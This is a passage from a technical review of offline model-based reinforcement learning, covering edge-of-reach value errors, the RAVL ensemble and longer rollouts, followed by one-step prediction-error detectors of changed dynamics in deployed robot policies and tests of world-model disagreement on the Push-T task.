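With the true model, MOBILE's score fell below 20 on five of the nine datasets, all for Hopper or Walker2d. Its score didn't drop on HalfCheetah medium-replay. It also seems to have dropped little on HalfCheetah medium, although that entry may be a misprint, since it repeats the medium-replay figure and doesn't match the 7% drop printed beside it. Sims and colleagues don't explain why HalfCheetah was mostly unaffected.

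The edge-of-reach paper tests only MOBILE but concludes that every method with a dynamics penalty would fail in the same way, because all the penalties vanish when the true model replaces the learned one. This argument is convincing for methods with short rollouts, such as MOPO, but less so for MOReL, whose rollouts run for up to 500 steps according to Ni and colleagues.

### Why short rollouts break value learning

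Once the model is perfect, the main remaining difference from ordinary online learning is that the rollouts stop early. A simple example shows why this matters. An agent on a number line starts at 0, moves one step left or right each time, and stops after two moves. Every reward is zero, so the true value of every state is also zero. The learner's initial value estimates are arbitrary, as in a neural network with random weights, and state 2 happens to start with a value of 5.

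The agent can reach state 2 only on its second and last move. The dataset of imagined transitions therefore contains moves into state 2 but no moves out of it. The Bellman update uses the value of state 2 as a target but never changes it. With a discount of 0.9, state 1 gets a false value of $0.9\times5=4.5$ and state 0 gets $0.9\times4.5=4.05$, so the policy learns to walk right. More rollouts don't help, because any rollout that reaches state 2 ends there. An online learner would continue from state 2, find no reward and lower its estimate.

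State −2 has the same problem, but if its initial value is −5, the error does no harm because the policy goes the other way. The policy moves toward overestimates, much as it does in model exploitation, although here the model is perfect. State 0 can also come at the end of a rollout, but rollouts start there too, so the learner updates its value.

Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier. When the dynamics are random, they allow policies a very small probability of reaching it earlier. They show that an error of $\epsilon$ in the value of such a state adds an error of $\gamma^{j}\epsilon$ to the value estimate $j$ steps before it.

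In the number-line example the false value stays at 5, but in a neural network it can grow without limit. The network uses the same weights for states 1 and 2, so an update that raises the value of state 1 usually raises that of state 2 too. Suppose that each increase of 1 at state 1 causes an increase of 1.2 at state 2. The next update raises state 1 by $0.9\times1.2=1.08$. Each increase is 8% larger than the one before, so after 100 rounds the increases are about 2,200 times their original size.

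Model-free offline methods have the same problem with actions missing from the dataset. Model rollouts solve it by letting the current policy try its own actions, but cutting the rollouts short creates a similar problem with missing states. The theorems behind MOReL and MOPO don't cover this problem because they assume full-length rollouts, while MOPO's code usually stops each rollout after one to five steps.

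### Tests of the explanation

To check that edge-of-reach states cause the failure, Sims and colleagues built a small task in which each action moves the agent a chosen amount on a plane. Episodes last 30 steps, but the training rollouts start inside a central square and stop after 10. The learner has the true dynamics, and its performance improved for about 25 epochs. The policy then began to drift towards places it had never visited. After about 160 epochs it was reaching edge-of-reach states, its value estimates exploded, and the final policy ignored the rewards altogether.

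They then repeated the run, replacing the learner's values with the correct ones only at edge-of-reach states. These states made up 0.4% of the states in training, and correcting their values was enough for the agent to learn the task. This is good causal evidence, since nothing else changed. The same intervention is impractical on the robot tasks, where the correct values are unknown.

The evidence from D4RL is less direct. When Sims and colleagues trained on Walker2d's medium-expert data with a learned model and no penalty, value estimates rose above $10^{10}$. At $\gamma=0.99$, a policy would need a reward of about $10^{8}$ at every step to reach that value. The model's average reward was 3.96 per step, the same as under the true dynamics. On the HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets they checked, the model's rewards were slightly lower than the true ones.

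Exaggerated rewards in the model therefore can't explain the explosion. Model error could still do less severe damage by making one action look slightly better than another. When Kidambi and colleagues removed MOReL's detector, performance also fell on three robots. Edge-of-reach states are an unlikely cause there, because at $\gamma=0.99$ a value 500 steps away has a weight of less than 1%.

### RAVL: an ensemble of value functions

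If the trouble lies in values that the learner never updates, a natural remedy is to detect those values directly. RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, drops the dynamics penalty and trains an ensemble of $N$ value functions, usually ten. Every member learns from the lowest estimate in the ensemble:

$$Q_n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,N}Q_i(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

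Where the learner has updated the values many times, the members agree and taking the minimum changes little. At an edge-of-reach state, each member still has its own arbitrary value, so the minimum is low. For ten normally distributed estimates, the expected minimum is 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.05, taking the minimum lowers the target by 0.08. If the ten estimates for state 2 on the number line average 5 with a standard deviation of 3, the target falls from 5 to about 0.4. An extra term in the training loss, taken from the model-free method EDAC, keeps the value functions from becoming too similar.

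In the task on the plane, the value functions in RAVL's ensemble disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL learned about as well as the version with the corrected values. An ensemble of value functions, like the one in Sedlmeier and colleagues' grid experiment, can reveal that the agent has no experience of acting in a state even when the dynamics model predicts perfectly there. Disagreement between dynamics models can't reveal this.

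RAVL's average score on D4RL was slightly higher with the true model than with the learned one, so it avoided the failure that MOBILE suffered. The comparison somewhat favors RAVL, however, because Sims and colleagues retuned the weight of its diversity term for the true model, raising it from 1 to 200 on Walker2d medium-expert. Retuning MOBILE's penalty weight would have had no effect, since the penalty is zero with the true model, but they could have given MOBILE longer rollouts. A perfect model accumulates no error, so a practitioner would have little reason to stop rollouts early. The experiment shows that a better model can make the short-rollout method fail, but not that it would hurt someone free to change the method.

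With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 over twelve datasets, including the random ones. MOBILE, the best penalised method, averaged 80.0, and EDAC averaged 76.0. RAVL came close to MOBILE without using any estimate of model error. It beat EDAC by about 13 points on HalfCheetah's medium and medium-replay data, where being free to depart from the behaviour policy may have helped.

### Did dynamics penalties work by accident?

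Sims and colleagues argue that the dynamics penalties in earlier methods work mainly because they happen to discourage edge-of-reach states, and only secondarily because they protect against model error. Far from the data, model uncertainty is higher and edge-of-reach states are more common, so penalizing uncertainty often penalizes those states too.

To support this, they compared MOPO's penalty with the variance of RAVL's value functions. The Pearson correlations were 0.49 on Hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. At a correlation of 0.49, a linear fit on one quantity explains about 24% of the variance in the other, and at 0.27 only about 7%. In the 2021 replay test, the penalty's Pearson correlations with true model error were 0.48 on Hopper and 0.42 on HalfCheetah. The two studies used different samples, so the figures aren't strictly comparable,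 but they give no reason to think the penalty tracks edge-of-reach states better than it tracks model error.

A more decisive experiment would take next states from the simulator but still penalize the policy for the learned ensemble's uncertainty. If that restored performance, it would show that the penalty helps even when there is no model error. Sims and colleagues don't report such a test.

The results on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data fit the paper's account. Using the true model without a penalty caused no loss there, and removing MOPO's penalty from a learned model had left the average return unchanged. This dataset apparently needs little protection, either from model error or from whatever else the penalty guards against. On Hopper and Walker2d, the procedure collapses without a penalty even when the dynamics are perfect, so the penalty must be doing something besides guarding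 against model error.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond D4RL. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that dynamics models for the main benchmarks are highly accurate, which lets the edge-of-reach problem dominate, and that model error could also contribute elsewhere. Their results on V-D4RL, a version of the benchmark in which the agent sees camera images, also suggest this, because RAVL did better there with a penalty on disagreement between dynamics models. The combination averaged 37.6, compared with 35.5 for the same base method with the penalty alone, a small gain given how widely the runs varied. There is good evidence that dynamics penalties also control runaway values, but not that they do little else.

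### Making rollouts longer

Another way to deal with edge-of-reach states is to stop cutting rollouts so short. A longer rollout gives the final, untrained value less weight, and it lets the policy act from states that a short rollout could reach only at the end. The cost is more accumulated model error, which NEUBAY, the penalty-free method of Ni and colleagues, limits by stopping a rollout when disagreement passes a threshold. Ni and colleagues set the threshold at different percentiles of the disagreement found in the dataset, which gave the following average scores on the twelve D4RL robot datasets:

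| Threshold for stopping a rollout | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 90th percentile | 22.5 |
| 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| 99.9th percentile | 69.6 |
| Largest disagreement in the dataset | 80.1 |

Stricter thresholds made performance much worse, and the value estimates rose far above the policies' actual returns. If model error were the main danger, stricter thresholds should have helped, since they discard the least reliable predictions. This is probably the best support from the robot tasks for Sims and colleagues' explanation, because the experiment uses learned models and changes only where the rollouts stop.

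NEUBAY needs a model whose predictions stay plausible for hundreds of steps. Ni and colleagues use layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed size at every step and so limits how far one prediction can move the state. Without it, predicted states on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data diverged after about ten steps. They also use 100 networks, and the average score fell from 80.1 to 65.9 with five.

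Ni and colleagues then added a penalty on disagreement to the same system. A small penalty left the average almost unchanged, at 80.4, and a heavy one reduced it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets. On Hopper medium, NEUBAY scored 54.2 without a penalty and 105.8 with one. It was also weak on a set of maze tasks, averaging 28.8 against 64.9 for the best model-based rival, and a penalty made it worse there. As in many earlier papers, they chose the settings for each dataset by real returns.

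*ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) went further and ran rollouts for the whole episode, up to 1,000 steps, while keeping a penalty. Its model encodes a starting state and then takes in a sequence of actions, so it can predict several steps ahead before it has to feed a predicted state back in. This slows the build-up of error. Predictions of the same state from different starting points serve as the ensemble, and the penalty is their total variance.

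They also ran MOPO with an ordinary ensemble for full episodes, which separates the effect of longer rollouts from that of a better model:

| Dataset | MOPO, short rollouts | MOPO, full episodes | ADM-v2, full episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper medium | 62.8 | 104.2 | 107.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 73.0 | −1.0 | 85.4 |
| Walker2d medium | 84.1 | 27.0 | 111.6 |
| All twelve datasets | 70.3 | 36.5 | 87.6 |

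Longer rollouts alone greatly improved the result on Hopper medium, one of the datasets where short rollouts had failed with the true model. They made the result much worse on HalfCheetah medium, which suggests that accumulated model error is a bigger problem for that robot than edge-of-reach states. Only the more accurate model did well on all three datasets. Ni and colleagues note that in the ADM-v2 experiments, long rollouts helped most under strong penalties, and very long ones could hurt when the penalty was light. Removing edge-of-reach states therefore doesn't remove the need to watch for model error, and may increase that need.

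Restricting the policy's choices can also make an uncertainty estimate unnecessary. In *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict the state at the end of a whole sequence of actions, or chunk. With chunks of ten actions, a 100-step rollout needs ten predictions instead of a hundred. A second network learns to imitate the chunks in the dataset. At each decision, the policy samples several chunks from this network and takes the one with the highest estimated value, so the model should seldom have to predict the results of kinds of behaviour absent from the data.

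The method, MAC, uses rollouts of more than 100 steps with no uncertainty penalty. Park and colleagues report that it performed best among offline model-based methods on difficult robot manipulation tasks, with datasets of up to 100 million transitions. It is still conservative, because the policy can only choose among imitations of recorded behaviour. This restriction suits a very large and varied dataset, which is likely to include good action chunks, but it would be a handicap on a task like MOPO's jumping HalfCheetah, which rewards behaviour that the recordings barely contain.

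## Detecting changed conditions after training from one-step prediction errors

When a trained policy runs in the real environment, a monitoring program can compare the outcome of each step with a dynamics model's prediction and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced a detector based on this idea, the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model (PEDM), which later studies usually treat as the main baseline.

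### The PEDM detector

PEDM works with any trained policy. Haider and colleagues run the policy under normal conditions for 50 episodes and train five networks on 90% of the data, each on its own random resample. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state, as MOPO's do. They use the other 10% to set the alarm threshold.

In operation, the detector takes the current state and the policy's action and draws 200 possible next states from each network. When the real next state arrives, the score is

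$$h_t=\min_{b\le 5,\;k\le 200}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat s^{(b,k)}_{t+1,i}-s_{t+1,i}\right)^2,$$

where $b$ numbers the networks, $k$ the samples and $i$ the $n$ components of the state. The detector flags the step if the score reaches the threshold.

Because the score uses the minimum error over 1,000 samples, a step counts as normal if any sample lands near the real outcome, which allows for ordinary noise. In the earlier example, the object on the polished floor landed at 1.6 when the models predicted about 1.0. With a predicted standard deviation of 0.05, the closest sample would typically be near 1.16, for a score of about 0.19. With a standard deviation of 0.5, some sample would almost certainly fall within a centimetre of 1.6, and the score would be practically zero.

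The experiments used four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), HalfCheetah, and two robot-arm tasks called Pusher and Reacher. At a random moment in each episode, Haider and colleagues introduced one of five disturbances and kept it until the end. They changed the robot's mass, multiplied the policy's actions by a constant, added a constant to them, added noise to them, or pushed on one body part with a steady force. Severe disturbances changed the original values by up to 100%. The AUROC for telling steps before the change from steps after it was:

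| Detector | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours, with actions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| RIQN | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network, with actions | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far a transition lies from those in the normal data. This distance includes the next state, so the detector can also detect unexpected outcomes, which may be why it comes closest to PEDM.

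PEDM detected minor disturbances, which changed values by about 1%, at close to chance level, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.58. The policy's reward also changed by no more than 1%, so Haider and colleagues consider these misses tolerable.

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) introduced RIQN, the recurrent implicit quantile network. It predicts a distribution for each sensor's future values from past readings but not the actions. Its low scores in the table should be read with some caution because Haider and colleagues could not reproduce its published results. PEDM did better than those published results in three environments and worse in four on a benchmark of sensor faults.

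### Why the residual can reveal a rule shift

Haider and colleagues also tried scoring each step by the variance of the 1,000 sampled predictions, which combines disagreement with predicted variance and ignores the real outcome:

| Score | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Variance of predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

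They suggest that the networks make similar, overconfident mistakes in abnormal states. But even if the networks were perfectly calibrated, the variance would miss many of these disturbances, just as disagreement missed the polished floor. If a fault halves every motor command after the policy issues it, the detector still receives the original command, so only the outcome changes. The same applies to models that predict camera images, and to a change in another agent's policy.

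On Cartpole, severe disturbances reduced the policy's reward by only 2%. The pole presumably stayed in familiar positions, so there was little input shift for the variance to detect. On HalfCheetah, the reward fell by 15%, and the variance detected the disturbances better, probably because the robot ended up in unfamiliar positions.

The detector needs the outcome of an action to compute the prediction error, so an alarm can change the next action at the earliest. That is soon enough to respond to a robot's weakening motor, but too late to prevent a fall if the robot has already stepped off a ledge.

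Danesh and Fern's detector predicts $\Delta$ steps into the future and, when the real observation arrives, computes its average distance from 40 sampled predictions. By their account, an anomaly can therefore go unnoticed for at least $\Delta$ steps. A larger $\Delta$ lengthens this delay but makes slow faults easier to detect. If a sensor drifts by 0.001 per step and its noise is 0.01, the drift is a tenth of the noise after one step but twice the noise after 20. In their tests, horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps gave similar results on average, and longer ones helped with sensor drift.

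### Choosing a threshold

An alarm needs a threshold as well as a good score, and usually only normal data are available to set it. Haider and colleagues tried using the largest residual in the validation data. This worked well on Cartpole but badly on HalfCheetah, where the average residual was a better threshold. They attributed the difference to the amount of data, since five validation episodes contain 1,000 steps on Cartpole and 5,000 on HalfCheetah. If residuals were independent, a new normal residual would exceed the largest of $n$ earlier ones with probability $1/(n+1)$, so normal residuals would exceed the HalfCheetah threshold about one-fifth as often as the Cartpole threshold.

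Suppose instead that the threshold lets 1% of normal steps raise an alarm. A 1,000-step episode then has $1000\times0.01=10$ false alarms on average. If steps are independent, the chance of having none is

$$0.99^{1000}\approx0.00004,$$

or about one episode in 23,000. To keep false alarms to 1% of episodes, the rate per step would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Real residuals are correlated, so false alarms tend to cluster and more episodes escape them, but the average is still ten.

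One remedy is to average the score over a window of recent steps. Averaging 20 independent scores divides their noise by $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, but leaves the effect of a lasting change at full size. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports that going from single steps to a 20-step window raised its detector's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and its average delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. The window doesn't reduce false alarms by itself. With the paper's threshold, about 5% of normal steps still raised an alarm, or about 50 in a 1,000-step episode.

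A cumulative sum (CUSUM), which Danesh and Fern used, has no fixed window. It adds up how far each residual $e_t$ exceeds its normal average $\nu$ plus some slack $k$, and never falls below zero:

$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k).$$

With a normal average of 0.10, a slack of 0.05 and an alarm level of 0.5, a fault that raises every residual to 0.25 adds 0.10 to the sum at each step. The sum reaches the alarm level on the fifth step, even if a single residual of 0.25 is not unusual. An isolated residual of 0.35 adds 0.20, which the next few normal steps cancel out. But a fault that raises the average only to 0.14 may never trigger the alarm, because the increase is smaller than the slack.

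*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) sets the alarm level for whole episodes. It computes the highest sum in each normal episode and chooses a level that only 1% of those episodes exceed, which deals directly with the arithmetic above. As printed, though, the algorithm resets negative sums to zero in operation but not during calibration. Sums in operation will therefore tend to be higher, and the real false-alarm rate is likely above 1%.

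### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal prediction, which UNIQ used to rescale its uncertainty, can use normal data to set a threshold that guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. With $n$ scores from normal operation sorted in ascending order, the threshold is the score at rank $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. For 999 scores and $\alpha=0.01$, this is the 990th. A new normal score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks among the others, so it exceeds the threshold at most 1% of the time.

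The argument assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new scores is equally likely. Steps within an episode break this assumption, because neighbouring residuals resemble each other and some phases, such as a landing, are harder to predict. Using one score per episode is safer. With 99 comparable normal episodes, setting the alarm level at their highest score gives a false alarm in at most 1% of new normal episodes. This guarantee covers only false alarms, because normal data can't show how large the residuals will be after an unknown change.

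*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) trains five conditional autoencoders. Each compresses the next state into a short code and reconstructs it, using the current state as an additional input. A transition unlike those in training should have a large reconstruction error. The detector flags a transition if all five errors are above a threshold, and the paper claims that this guarantees a detection rate of $1-\delta$.

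The calibration data come only from the training environment, and the threshold is the $\delta$-quantile of the normal errors. With $\delta=0.05$, a single network would therefore flag about 95% of normal transitions. It would also flag at least 95% of abnormal ones if their errors are generally no smaller than normal errors, but this assumption can't be confirmed from normal data. Requiring the errors of all five networks to exceed the threshold reduces the false-positive rate, but only to about 77% if the errors are independent, and it lowers the guaranteed detection rate to 75%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate.

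The autoencoders are more useful than the guarantee built on them. On altered versions of four environments, they averaged an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for PEDM. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the guarantee doesn't explain this difference.

### Anomalies that show only across several steps

PEDM scores each transition separately, so it can miss a fault that makes no single transition look strange. Nasvytis and colleagues tested this with noise whose strength never changed. At first the noise at each step was independent of the noise before it. At a random moment it became correlated over time, for example by following

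$$Y_t=0.95\,Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise. A smudge on a camera lens has a similar effect, since it produces a run of related errors instead of scattered ones.

PEDM's average AUROC was 0.51 on a plain series of such noise, 0.59 when the noise affected the agent's observations and 0.57 when it affected the environment's state. It did well only in some Reacher settings. Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, has no dynamics model. It computes hundreds of statistics, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values, from the last ten values of each state component. An isolation forest then scores the result by how few random splits separate it from normal examples. DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 and 0.83 on the two versions of the plain series, and it beat PEDM in most of the other settings.

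The same paper repeated the five kinds of disturbance from the PEDM study on Cartpole and Reacher. Averaged over both tasks, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Minor disturbances | Severe disturbances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PEDM | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| DEXTER | 0.74 | 0.65 |

PEDM was far better than DEXTER at detecting sudden, severe changes, and with a cumulative sum it detected those on Cartpole within three steps on average. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors. Oddly, DEXTER did worse on severe disturbances than on minor ones. The researchers attribute its weakness on severe changes to its need for a longer window, but this doesn't explain why it detected minor changes better.

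DEXTER is also slow. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replace its 794 statistics per component with two. One is the average over the window, which captures a lasting shift. The other measures how closely the latest value $x_w$ resembles the earlier ones:

$$k=c\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w-x_i)^2\right),$$

where $c$ and $\sigma$ are scaling constants. This number falls when the latest value jumps away from the rest of the window. Aljaafari and colleagues report about 600 times less computation and an average accuracy about five percentage points higher than strong baselines, which suggests that most of DEXTER's statistics were unnecessary for these tests.

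### Where detectors stood in 2026

The experiments on PEDM and DEXTER compared steps after a change with earlier steps in the same episode, so a score that naturally rises during an episode can look like a good detector. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured this effect in *OOD-RL-Bench* by labelling the last two-thirds of normal LunarLander episodes as abnormal. One detector, based on how quickly nearby trajectories diverge, scored an AUROC of 0.81 although nothing had changed. PEDM and ensemble disagreement scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

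Their benchmark therefore compares each score after a change with the score at the same time step in an unchanged episode with the same random seed. They first applied it to a single LunarLander policy with nine kinds of anomaly, in July 2026. In November they reported on six environments with ten policies each, using the four anomalies that were suitable in all of them:

| Detector | AUROC, LunarLander | AUROC, six environments |
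| --- | --- | --- |
| ACTI | – | 0.958 |
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.917 |
| DEXTER | – | 0.905 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.898 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.864 |

PEDM's lead over disagreement was much larger on LunarLander, probably in part because of the choice of anomalies. Three of the four anomalies in the larger study corrupt the recorded observations, which creates unfamiliar inputs that disagreement can detect. The fourth is a stuck actuator, so the study's six-environment average is a weak test of how well detectors find changes to the dynamics. The LunarLander set also includes three such changes, and PEDM was the best detector for all of them. It reached 0.927 when every movement was scaled up, but only 0.636 when the scaling applied just to steps on which the main engine fired.

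ACTI, the new method in the November study, compares a model that predicts the next state with another that predicts the previous state from the next one. The backward model turned out to be unnecessary. A version with only the forward model had practically the same AUROC and raised its alarms about two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend that simpler version. It measures how unusual the prediction error is for that moment in the episode, then averages over 20 steps:

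$$z_t=\frac{|\ell_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)},\qquad S_t=\frac1{20}\sum_{j=0}^{19}z_{t-j}.$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the negative log-probability of the real transition, and $\mu(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ are its mean and standard deviation at step $t$ under normal conditions. PEDM received neither adjustment in the comparison. ACTI led PEDM by 0.041, and averaging alone added 0.040 at medium severity, so PEDM might close most of the gap with the same treatment. The adjustment for time requires episodes that follow a similar schedule, which a robot that runs continuously may not have.

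The two studies also show how much the threshold matters. On LunarLander, PEDM had the best AUROC but the slowest alarm, which came an average of 272 steps after the change, out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the largest validation residual. In the November study, the threshold was set so that 5% of normal steps exceeded it, and the delay was 12.5 steps. The environments and anomalies also differed, but the threshold is probably the main reason for the shorter delay. Catching 95% of abnormal steps would have required false alarms on 22% of normal steps with PEDM and 13% with ACTI.

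### Whether alarms prevent accidents

A detector can rank abnormal steps well but still warn too late or warn about harmless changes. In *Can you trust your Agent?* (2024), Haider, Roscher and colleagues examined both problems with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and carries it to a target. The policy succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes. They then ran 100 episodes under each of five changed conditions and counted the episodes in which the robot dropped the box to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

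Haider and colleagues replayed each of these 198 episodes to find out which drops were preventable. They switched the robot to doing nothing at earlier and earlier moments until the drop no longer happened. Doing nothing could have prevented 151 of the drops, but on average the switch had to come 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the condition.

PEDM's AUROC for telling changed episodes from normal ones was 0.90. With a threshold that 1% of normal steps exceed, its alarms compared with the drops as follows:

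| Change | Episodes with a drop | Preventable drops | Drops with an alarm in time | Episodes without a drop that had an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

On average, PEDM warned in time for 65% of drops and raised an alarm in 81% of the episodes without a drop. Two simpler detectors, based on nearest neighbours and a recurrent network, warned in time for 52% and 55% of drops and raised slightly more unnecessary alarms. The timing of a warning depends on when a change first affects the outcome. For example, a heavier box behaves normally until the robot tries to lift it, which leaves few steps for a warning.

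Most of these unnecessary alarms correctly detected changed conditions, since every episode in the table involved a real change. The residual measures how surprising an outcome is, and a surprising outcome may be harmless. Lowering the rate of false alarms on normal steps would not solve this problem.

The percentages imply that PEDM gave a timely warning in about 122 of the 198 episodes with a drop. If the robot had stopped at each alarm, and if stopping earlier than necessary was also safe, it would have avoided most of the drops. Haider and colleagues didn't run the detector and the fallback together, so this is a reconstruction and doesn't show that alarms made the robot safer. Stopping at each alarm would also have cut short many episodes that had no drop. With the heavier box, PEDM raised an alarm in about 39 of the 70 episodes without a drop, and the policy still completed the task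 in 82 of all 100 episodes.

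## The slippery-floor test of disagreement in a visual world model

In the PEDM experiments, each simulated robot's state is a short list of numbers. A robot that works from camera images has no such list, so its dynamics model, usually called a world model, compresses each image into learned features, called the latent state, and predicts how they will change. LOMPO, the method in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (2020), penalises the policy for disagreement in the latent model, much as MOPO does for its own uncertainty estimate. Plan2Explore, from *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), instead rewards disagreement, to draw an agent towards unfamiliar states. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), Khan and Šiljak tested whether disagreement rises when the physical world changes.

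### A frozen encoder and three predictors

The test used the world model from *DINO-WM* (2024) on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A pretrained image encoder turns each camera frame into 256 patches of 384 features. The encoder's weights are frozen, and only the predictor is trained. The predictor takes the last three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the commanded actions, and outputs the features of the next frame. It isn't given the block's position or speed, so it can get them only from the images. To plan, a search program looks for actions whose predicted features match those of a goal image.

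The predictor outputs a single set of features, with no predicted variance to use as a penalty or an alarm. Khan and Šiljak therefore trained three predictors on random samples of the recordings and measured how far apart their outputs were. They also trained a probe, a small network that estimates the block's position from the features. On held-out data, the probe is accurate to 2.7 pixels, in a frame 512 pixels wide where the block is 120 pixels across. Physical error is the distance between the probe's estimate from the predicted features and the block's true position in the simulator.

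An imagined rollout uses only one real frame and a list of actions, so a floor that becomes slippery halfway through can't affect the predictors' disagreement. Khan and Šiljak therefore used one-step monitoring for every test of a changed world. In this setup, the predictors receive the last three real frames and predict the next one, so their input can at least show the block sliding after the pusher lets go, which is the evidence of a slippery floor.

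### Results when the world changed

Each test compared 200 rollouts with copies that had the same start and the same actions but no change. The entries are ratios to the unchanged copy, so 1 means no effect:

| Change during the rollout | Physical error | Residual | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
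| 80-pixel shove to the block | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting | 1.04 | – | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, physical error nearly tripled and the residual doubled, while disagreement fell by about a quarter. The lighting change did not alter the physics (the 1.04 comes from the probe's errors on the relit images), but it raised disagreement more than any physical change did. The shove was measured at the step when it happened, before it could affect the predictors' input, so the disagreement ratio had to be 1.00. Two steps later, when the input included the displaced block, the ratio was 0.74. The sluggish arm changed none of the three measures.

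With a threshold that 5% of unchanged rollouts exceed, disagreement flagged 2% of the rollouts on the slippery floor and 3% of those with a shove, so an alarm based on it would have gone off less often than in normal operation. The residual flagged 85% of the rollouts with a shove.

These changes also alter how much the block moves, and disagreement normally rises with movement (the rank correlation with displacement is 0.57). On the slippery floor the block moved almost twice as far as usual, which should have raised disagreement. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar displacement, disagreement still fell in all five groups, to between 0.55 and 0.86 of its usual level. An apparent response to different fixed levels of friction failed the same check, so they don't count it as evidence.

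The probe is a weaker part of the test. Its median error on real frames from the monitoring tests was 4.8 pixels, not far below the median physical error of 7.9 pixels. To cancel any bias in the probe, Khan and Šiljak replaced the block's true position with the probe's reading of the real next frame. The slippery-floor ratio rose from 2.79 to 3.04, so probe bias doesn't explain the effect.

### Familiar conditions and longer rollouts

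When nothing changed, disagreement predicted one-step error reasonably well. Its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, close to what Lu and colleagues found when they replayed HalfCheetah rollouts. The correlation was still 0.41 after controlling for how far the block moved. In imagined rollouts, it fell to 0.22 by step 15. Giving the predictors three real frames at the start instead of one made no difference.

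Disagreement kept growing during these rollouts even as it predicted error less well. Since error grows too, pooling all the steps makes disagreement look like a better signal than it is. The step number alone ranked the pooled errors as well as disagreement did.

The decline isn't directly comparable with the 2021 replay test, because Lu and colleagues scored each imagined step by itself, whereas the physical error at step 15 includes errors from earlier steps. The low correlation shows that disagreement is a poor guide to where a long rollout will end up, but a penalty on individual steps could still be useful.

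### Why the predictors agree about a sliding block

One possible explanation is that the frozen features don't contain the change. Khan and Šiljak tested this by training a classifier to tell three-frame windows recorded after a change from the matching windows without it. Its AUROC was 0.77 for the slippery floor and 1.00 for the lighting, so both changes are detectable in the features. They concede that the classifier may have used where the block ended up instead of how it moved. But the probe can locate the block to within a few pixels, and on the slippery floor the block travelled a median of 46 pixels across the three frames, so its motion should be recoverable. The AUROC was only about 0.6 for friction between pusher and block and for the sluggish arm, so missing information in the features may be part of the explanation for those two changes.

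To test whether the predictors use motion, they then replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes all movement from the history. On the slippery floor, this lowered the feature error of the original, fully trained predictor by 2.5% and raised that of the three new ones by 2 to 3%. The original predictor's median block error fell from 16.4 to 16.1 pixels. Substituting frames from a different rollout instead raised feature error by 6 to 65% and disagreement by 24 to 28%. The predictors evidently use what the earlier frames show, but hardly use the block's motion between them.

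Little in the training data required the predictors to infer the block's speed or the floor's friction. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action nearly determine the next frame, and the block's speed adds almost no information. Friction was the same in every recording, so a predictor could fit the data perfectly without estimating it.

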